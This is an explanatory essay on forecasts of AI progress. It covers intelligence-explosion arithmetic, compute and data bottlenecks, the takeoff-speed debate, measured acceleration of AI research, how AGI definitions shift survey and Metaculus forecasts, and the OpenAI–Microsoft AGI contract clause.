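If r stayed at 1.2, the math would give infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for that case, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without more people or hardware. They also point out that the acceleration could be temporary. Software has limits, and r would fall as software approached them.

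The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how fast it is. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If that cut the first doubling to one month, even the r = 0.7 case would produce ten doublings in two and a half years, although each would take longer than the one before.

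None of the columns contains a jump, which would appear as a step in the curve. These curves only bend. Forethought says that the intelligence explosion it describes needs no discontinuous jumps, only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research. Governments could still be unprepared, because even smooth progress can be faster than lawmaking.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. If software doubled twice while accumulated research doubled once, r would be 2. Forethought collected figures on software improvement. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months. For language models it halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, partly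 because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 did fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, halving about every nine months.

In a companion paper on how quick and how big an intelligence explosion would be, Forethought used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the low end progress fizzles out, and at the high end it accelerates sharply. Forethought estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

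A newer estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is lower, at about 0.6 for a ratio that plays the same role as r in the model above. They measured capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports about their own work, they estimated the actual increase at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and dividing 9% by 15% gives the ratio. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and the 9% figure has been rising lately. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

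### When computing power runs short

Research also requires experiments, which need computing power. Forethought therefore models research as the product of two inputs, thinking and computing power for experiments, and holds the computing power constant.

A small change to the arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that with a fixed stock of computers, making the AI researchers four times as productive only doubles the pace of research. Each doubling of R then takes 2^(1−r/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 that is 1.32, so the explosion becomes a slowdown, and r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. In the worst case, the computers set a fixed maximum pace, research piles up at a constant rate, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, however clever the researchers are. (Anyone doing this sum has to check that their estimate of r doesn't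 already allow for scarce computers, or they will count the same obstacle twice.)

The main question is whether extra thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to answer it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the paper's baseline model, thinking and computing power substitute for each other quite well, so a shortage of computing power would do little to stop an explosion. In a second model, which accounts for experiments having to grow with frontier models, the two are complements, and a shortage would be a severe constraint. Four companies over a decade provide too little data to decide between the models.

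Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more of them. That helps as long as experiments on small models are a good guide to large ones.

Ege Erdil, one of the best-known defenders of the bottleneck view, doubts that research can advance much faster than everything else. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that software research depends on computing power, data and thinking, so automating the thinking alone would achieve less than people expect. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. History gives this view some support, because software has improved while companies were buying more and more hardware, and nobody has seen it improve for long on a fixed amount.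 But for the same reason, history can't show that progress would stall if the hardware stopped growing.

Data could be another bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds at large scale, AI researchers who invent better methods would be working on the smaller source of efficiency gains. But they could also filter and generate data, and the experiments used far less computing power than training a frontier model does.

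Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that human researchers concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the ones that lead to breakthroughs. A million copies of one model might do this even more, because they would all favor the same ideas.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on warning signs

The safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will eventually speed up progress enormously, but they disagree about how much warning people will get.

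In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that a modest change in a mind can make a vast difference to what it can do, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have built cities and rockets.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, so a small change could improve that skill greatly. AI companies do select for useful skills, which leaves much less room for a small change to produce a large gain. Any AI that could transform the economy would have a slightly worse predecessor that was already very valuable, and somebody would build that one first. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it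 first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, world output takes more than twenty years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic change in history.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, they struggled to find near-term predictions on which they differed, but eventually found one. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result should double the odds that a neutral observer gives Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. That is a modest shift, especially as both had thought the result unlikely.

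Christiano and Yudkowsky may also be looking at different curves. The average of many abilities can rise steadily even if a particular dangerous ability appears suddenly, so both can be right. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one job in 200. At 99% per step, it finishes 60% of them. A developer who tracks single steps sees steady improvement, while a customer sees a useless product become useful within a release or two. Something like this may have happened with the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, which GPT-6 Astra could break into and GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

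### Ten years of progress at once

AI Impacts, a research project founded by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, searched the history of technology for discontinuities. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. It looked for jumps of at least ten years, and classed jumps of a hundred years or more as large. By 2020 it had found ten events with a well-supported jump of more than a century, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power for a given weight.

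Discontinuities do happen, but the researchers looked for likely cases, which makes them seem more common than they are. Some had ordinary causes. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 is among the ten because somebody paid for a span nearly twice as long as any before it. An AI company could produce a jump in the same way, by paying for an unusually large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that this may partly explain that model's lead. If so, progress could return to its earlier pace.

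In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the Capabilities Index from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to 174. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled a little over four months of progress. Fable came out about two months after Astra, so it was roughly two months ahead of the trend. By AI Impacts' standard, a ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of about 140 points at once.

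AI Impacts' ten-year standard is demanding for a field that moves this fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its reasoning model o3. A release that gained 44 points, twice that difference, would represent about three years of progress. It might overwhelm existing safety plans and still fall short of the ten-year standard.

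Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test called WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such tight limits.

#### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss shows a much sharper change than the Index. Before a language model learns to act as an assistant, it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies mostly harness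 the intelligence that comes from the simple process of learning to predict text, so loss is the measure to track.

Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. This is closer to AI Impacts' standard than anything on the Index, although the gain came over several models.

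The change may have an ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The company's president described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve was too flat before February and too steep afterwards, and human researchers did most of the work. The account fits the dates well, and anyone who credits the change to AI should have to show that AI explains it better.

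The measurements may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the test sample was small, that GPT-4o divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, so most of the 22-point gap between them came from later training by trial and error. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, makes the same criticism in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while calling loss an excellent research tool. And loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky responded to the graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would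 fall where on this y-axis".

The loss broke its trend in 2026, but the Capabilities Index and METR's own index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from a Swedish news site, describes METR's hypothesis that the measures diverged because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text as they work.

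### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development to AI, though the company doesn't consider full automation inevitable.

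A share of 26% needn't make research much faster. If those projects took no human time and nothing else changed, the same staff would finish the whole programme 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. They would finish it 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%, unless computers ran short first, so the last few percent add far more speed than all the rest. This seems the best reason to expect a sudden jump around full automation, because it applies even if AI's share of the work rises quite steadily.

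In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible sudden jumps. They propose that if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress.

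For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress had about doubled in speed, and that AI might account for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Some Anthropic staff guessed much higher in informal polls, up to 12 times, but METR gave those answers little weight.

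The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in response to the report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect fully automated AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Several of their methods extrapolate recent trends linearly or exponentially, and so depend heavily on a few months of data from one company.

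In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the acceleration in the Capabilities Index in 2024, when Anthropic's showed nothing similar. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because coding agents were too weak then.

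Combining companies' figures can also show an acceleration that none of the companies experienced. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of frontier companies' total revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's grew about tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up a larger share of the revenue.

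If Mowshowitz is right about unreleased models, they make nostalgebraist's explanation harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. But he says the internal models that METR added to the graph continue to climb at the faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the same graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. A larger model could explain the jump, and AI assistance could explain the steeper line, but the unredacted data are too sparse to separate the two effects.

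METR later found a weakness in models that matters for full automation. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues gave models longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, but did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Choosing which experiments are worth running also calls for judgement. If people still have to do it, AI will not take over the last few percent of research, where most of the speedup would come from.

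## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

Nobody knows when AI will take over the last few percent of AI research, or when it will be able to do the rest of human work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do everything people do for a living. Their forecasts when the question was about tasks were 69 years apart from their forecasts when it was about occupations.

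### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a survey by AI Impacts. The organization wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

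Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These dates aren't the median answers, though people often call them medians.

The forecast date for machines being able to do every job was 75 years later than the date for every task in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. The date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, because jobs are made up of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

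*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap is also present in the raw answers, so averaging didn't create it. Asked for the chance that machines would reach that point within 20 years, the median respondent gave 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

### Why the two dates differ

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people asked about occupations were probably not gloomier or more cautious than the others. But the two questions differed in more than one word.

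People reached the occupation question only after estimating when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought hard about a difficult case may well give a later date. (The most popular answers were computing and mathematical jobs, which suggests that many respondents had their own work in mind.)

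Only the task question also included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This could explain a small gap, but not one this large. If both questions describe the same event, a person who gives it a 30% chance without disruption and a 2% chance overall must think the chance of avoiding disruption for 20 years is at most 7% (2 divided by 30), and few researchers can have been that pessimistic.

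In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two misreadings. People may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they may have estimated when AI would actually replace workers, although AI Impacts had told them to disregard economic deployment. The second misreading is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their review of AGI forecasting for RAND when they write that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability. Since the mistake got through RAND's checks, some of the researchers surveyed probably made it too.

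The survey therefore shows that wording, instructions and earlier questions together have a large effect on forecasts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing "task" or "occupation". To do that, AI Impacts would have to change only that word.

The survey by Grace and colleagues tested how the form of a question changes forecasts. Everyone read the same description of an event, but half of the respondents gave the year by which it would have a stated probability, and the other half gave its probability by a stated year. For machines that can do every task, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it at 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

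Adamczewski would combine the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 50% date of 2073, because people otherwise quote the earlier date and forget the other. Of 20 papers he checked that cited the survey, seven gave at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks and one gave both, though this is a small sample. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions describe one event, but if respondents pictured two different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

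The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved after three years. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it does not seem to have published them.

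### Recent forecasts and the events they concern

Most newer forecasts give earlier dates, but for different things. Shane Legg's 65% probability, which the news site Digg reported in November 2026, is for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. The date Ege Erdil gave in the November debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast is for full automation. The forecasters also differ, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel surveyed in April and May, while anyone can submit forecasts to Metaculus.

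| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, September 2026 | "AGI", with no definition or test | Already here |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes four set tests | Median of September 2027 |
| Hassabis, second half of 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
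| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | "General" AI: one system that passes four harder tests, including one with a robot | Median of November 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
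| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Legg and Hassabis give similar dates for AGI but seem to mean different things by it. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that has learned only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. Hardly any human could pass this test, and it is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI, which includes the work of the greatest scientists.

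Of the definitions in the table that have exact conditions, the Forecasting Research Institute's is the most demanding. The system must be for sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as a human worker, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Because it must do this in every occupation, the forecast date depends on the one that is hardest for AI, so AI could surpass nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers years before it met this definition.

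The 2050 date also assumes that this kind of AGI will exist before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's other figure, a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, would bring the overall chance to 50% in about 2057. These estimates are rough because they combine median answers that may come from different people.

The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists, not the chance that AGI would exist. This avoids the need for a judge, but each panelist has to guess how colleagues will apply the definition as well as what AI will be able to do. The forecasts are even harder to interpret because a footnote in the Institute's summary describes the event differently, as AI outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

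### How Metaculus would decide

Metaculus has to settle its questions, so each has detailed rules. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the tests for weakly general AI. Barnett (2020) posed the harder question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and Manifold's question of the same name copies its rules in full. In both cases, a single system has to pass all four tests.

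| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, multiple-choice questions that need everyday knowledge | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a set of exam-style questions |
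| Technical skill | 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four weaker tests as met, each by a different OpenAI model. Only the 1980s Atari game was left. The date for weakly general AI may therefore depend largely on when somebody gets a general model to play that game under these rules.

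That would explain why the two forecasts moved so differently between October 2025 and the second half of 2026. The median for general AI moved almost three years earlier, from October 2033 to November 2030, while the median for weakly general AI moved about three weeks later.

The Metaculus forecasts also fit together badly. Forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be around January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The forecasts come from different groups of people, 357 for superintelligence and about 1,900 for general AI, and adding medians gives only an approximate date. Still, someone who expected robotics to lag could consistently believe in this order, because a machine might surpass every scientist before it could assemble a model car.

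Metaculus's rules for the general AI question specify precisely what a system has to do, but they don't require a demonstration. Metaculus can also settle the question on a developer's credible statement that its system could pass the tests.

### Disagreement about words and disagreement about the world

The same experts can give dates decades apart, depending on which event they are asked to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, 20 years before they expect AGI. They think AI will have large effects before it meets the Institute's definition of AGI. On average they gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, but their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A newspaper could truthfully report that this panel expects enormous change within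 14 years, or that it thinks AGI is a quarter of a century away.

Individual forecasters also make separate predictions for different milestones. In early 2026, Todd gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. He thought revenue trends pointed to AI that could do a wide range of jobs by 2030.

Asking different people about the same event is a better way to measure their disagreement about the world. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that machines could do every task within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Everyone saw the same definition, although they may have interpreted it differently. Many didn't realise how far apart they were, and only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

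The Millennium Prize problems leave less room for interpretation, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a solution. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. This was a real disagreement about what AI would be able to do, and within about a year the Riemann proof had done much to settle it. A proof could not settle a disagreement about when AGI will arrive between two people who define AGI differently.

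Lifland and his colleagues expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027 unless companies slow down, while Erdil forecasts 2040 for the automation of all occupations. Part of the 13-year gap comes from this difference in what they are forecasting. But Erdil also doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, so they would still disagree if they used the same definition.

Recent track records haven't shown who is right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been too cautious on at least one short-term question. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while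 the survey was still open. Todd found that superforecasters also underestimated recent progress more than other groups did. Both of the panel's AGI dates may therefore be too late, though these short-term errors are weak evidence about events two decades away.

### RAND's review of the methods

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They don't estimate how much of the disagreement comes from definitions.

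A reader comparing AGI forecasts can ask which of three stages each one concerns: a capable system existing inside a company, people using it widely, or measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast when a system will exist, while economists forecast its effects. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

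The review covers four main methods, each with its own bias:

- **Expert surveys** are sensitive to wording, and past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they made the forecast. The evidence for this habit comes from a limited set of predictions.
- **Forecasting sites and markets** need a question that somebody can settle, which usually means a narrower and easier target than AGI. That probably makes their dates too early.
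- **Models based on computing power** estimate when developers will have enough of it to match some standard, such as the human brain. The best known gave a median of around 2050 in 2020. With newer data, similar models give about 2030.
- **Extending recent trends** works only while the trends last.

Forecasts from all of these approaches have moved towards earlier dates. The methods are less independent than Sarma and colleagues suggest when they treat this shared shift as a stronger signal, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all watch the same product launches and read one another's forecasts.

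The biggest gap in AGI forecasting is the lack of a track record, since no forecast of AGI has yet come due. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of intermediate milestones, which would come due sooner, and independent checks on the most influential models. They advise governments to prepare for a range of outcomes instead of choosing one date. In RAND exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

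### Does the wording change what the public thinks?

Only about one in ten people outside the field know what the letters AGI stand for. Pollsters therefore have to describe it, and the answers they get depend partly on the description.

Anthropic avoided the term "AGI" in *The AI expectations gap* (2026), which compares surveys of its staff and of US adults from August. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Disagreement over what "AGI" means can't explain that gap, because the question was about a specific achievement. The two groups also largely agreed about what AI could already do. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gap for another specific event. The public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2037, nine years later than superforecasters did.

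The form of a question can greatly change the answers of people who are unsure. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an experiment that the Institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with some unlikely events as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many of them probably had no settled number in mind. The experiment varied the answer format and the examples, but not the term used for the AI.

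None of these results isolates the effect of saying "AGI" or "superintelligence". Field's survey experiment doesn't either, because it compared warnings about technology with an ordinary news article. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe, but the poll alone can't show how many would have said the same about "AGI" or "AI that can do any office job". A pollster could find out by giving everyone the same description of a system and randomly varying only its name. If support for a ban changed with the name, campaigners and companies would have a reason to choose their words carefully.

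## What happened when AGI was written into a contract

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a direct financial reason to care what "AGI" meant, because under their contract Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies reportedly changed the definition once, then changed who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved it, and in April 2026 stopped making their payments depend on AGI.

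### A licence for everything short of AGI

When OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, on 22 July, it said that building a product to cover its computing costs would change its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft could sell technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI, but not AGI itself. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says that excluding AGI was probably an easy concession at the time, because AGI seemed far away.

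The announcement described AGI as "a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach", able to master more fields than any one person. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, set a different standard. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it repeats almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that did payroll, drove lorries and answered customers' complaints might meet that standard without being able to do scientific work like Curie's.

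OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. In 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's statement that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". A declaration would therefore have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable intellectual property (IP), mainly models and the methods for making them, from Microsoft, which had paid for much of the work. The definition of AGI was so vague that even an impartial board would have found it hard to apply.

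### A test based on profit

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement had added a profit threshold to the definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes its report that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI capped investors' returns. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI would still have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

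Neither company has confirmed the $100 billion figure in its public statements about the partnership, but evidence from Musk's case makes it plausible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) takes the $92 billion from Microsoft's planning documents of early 2023. California Insider adds that this target was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation adjustments, until Microsoft had received it. If the definition of AGI followed the target, the threshold would have more than doubled in under four years, regardless of progress in the technology.

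The number made the definition less vague and protected Microsoft, since OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until it had a system that could repay its investors. But profit is a poor measure of ability. If rivals sold equally good systems cheaply, AI could do most of the world's work without OpenAI ever earning $100 billion. OpenAI could also raise or lower its profits by changing its prices and spending. And the reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system qualified years before the money arrived, leaving the companies to settle a disagreement about a business forecast.

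### The expert panel of October 2025

By mid-2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in open conflict. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the company could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Each view suited the finances of the company its holder ran, though both men may have been sincere. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring to get the clause removed.

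Outsiders couldn't tell exactly how much Microsoft stood to lose. In January, Microsoft (2025) had said, without mentioning AGI, that its access to OpenAI's IP, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface (API) all continued through 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the Journal's account, in which a declaration of AGI would end the partnership and cut Microsoft off from future products.

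OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum in September and a full agreement in October. OpenAI (2025) announced the terms on 28 October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

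These terms made a declaration less dangerous for Microsoft, but a lot of money still depended on it. Reuters puts the revenue share at about 20%, so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. As a shareholder with a stake of about 27%, Microsoft would have owned roughly $0.54 billion of that, leaving it about $1.46 billion worse off before tax.

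The panel ended an arrangement in which, Fortune (2025) reports, OpenAI itself judged whether it had reached AGI. But independent experts can still disagree about what AGI is, and in their announcement the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what test it would use. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February that the contractual definition "remains the same", but they didn't give it. The public therefore doesn't know whether the panel would have had to consider the $100 billion.

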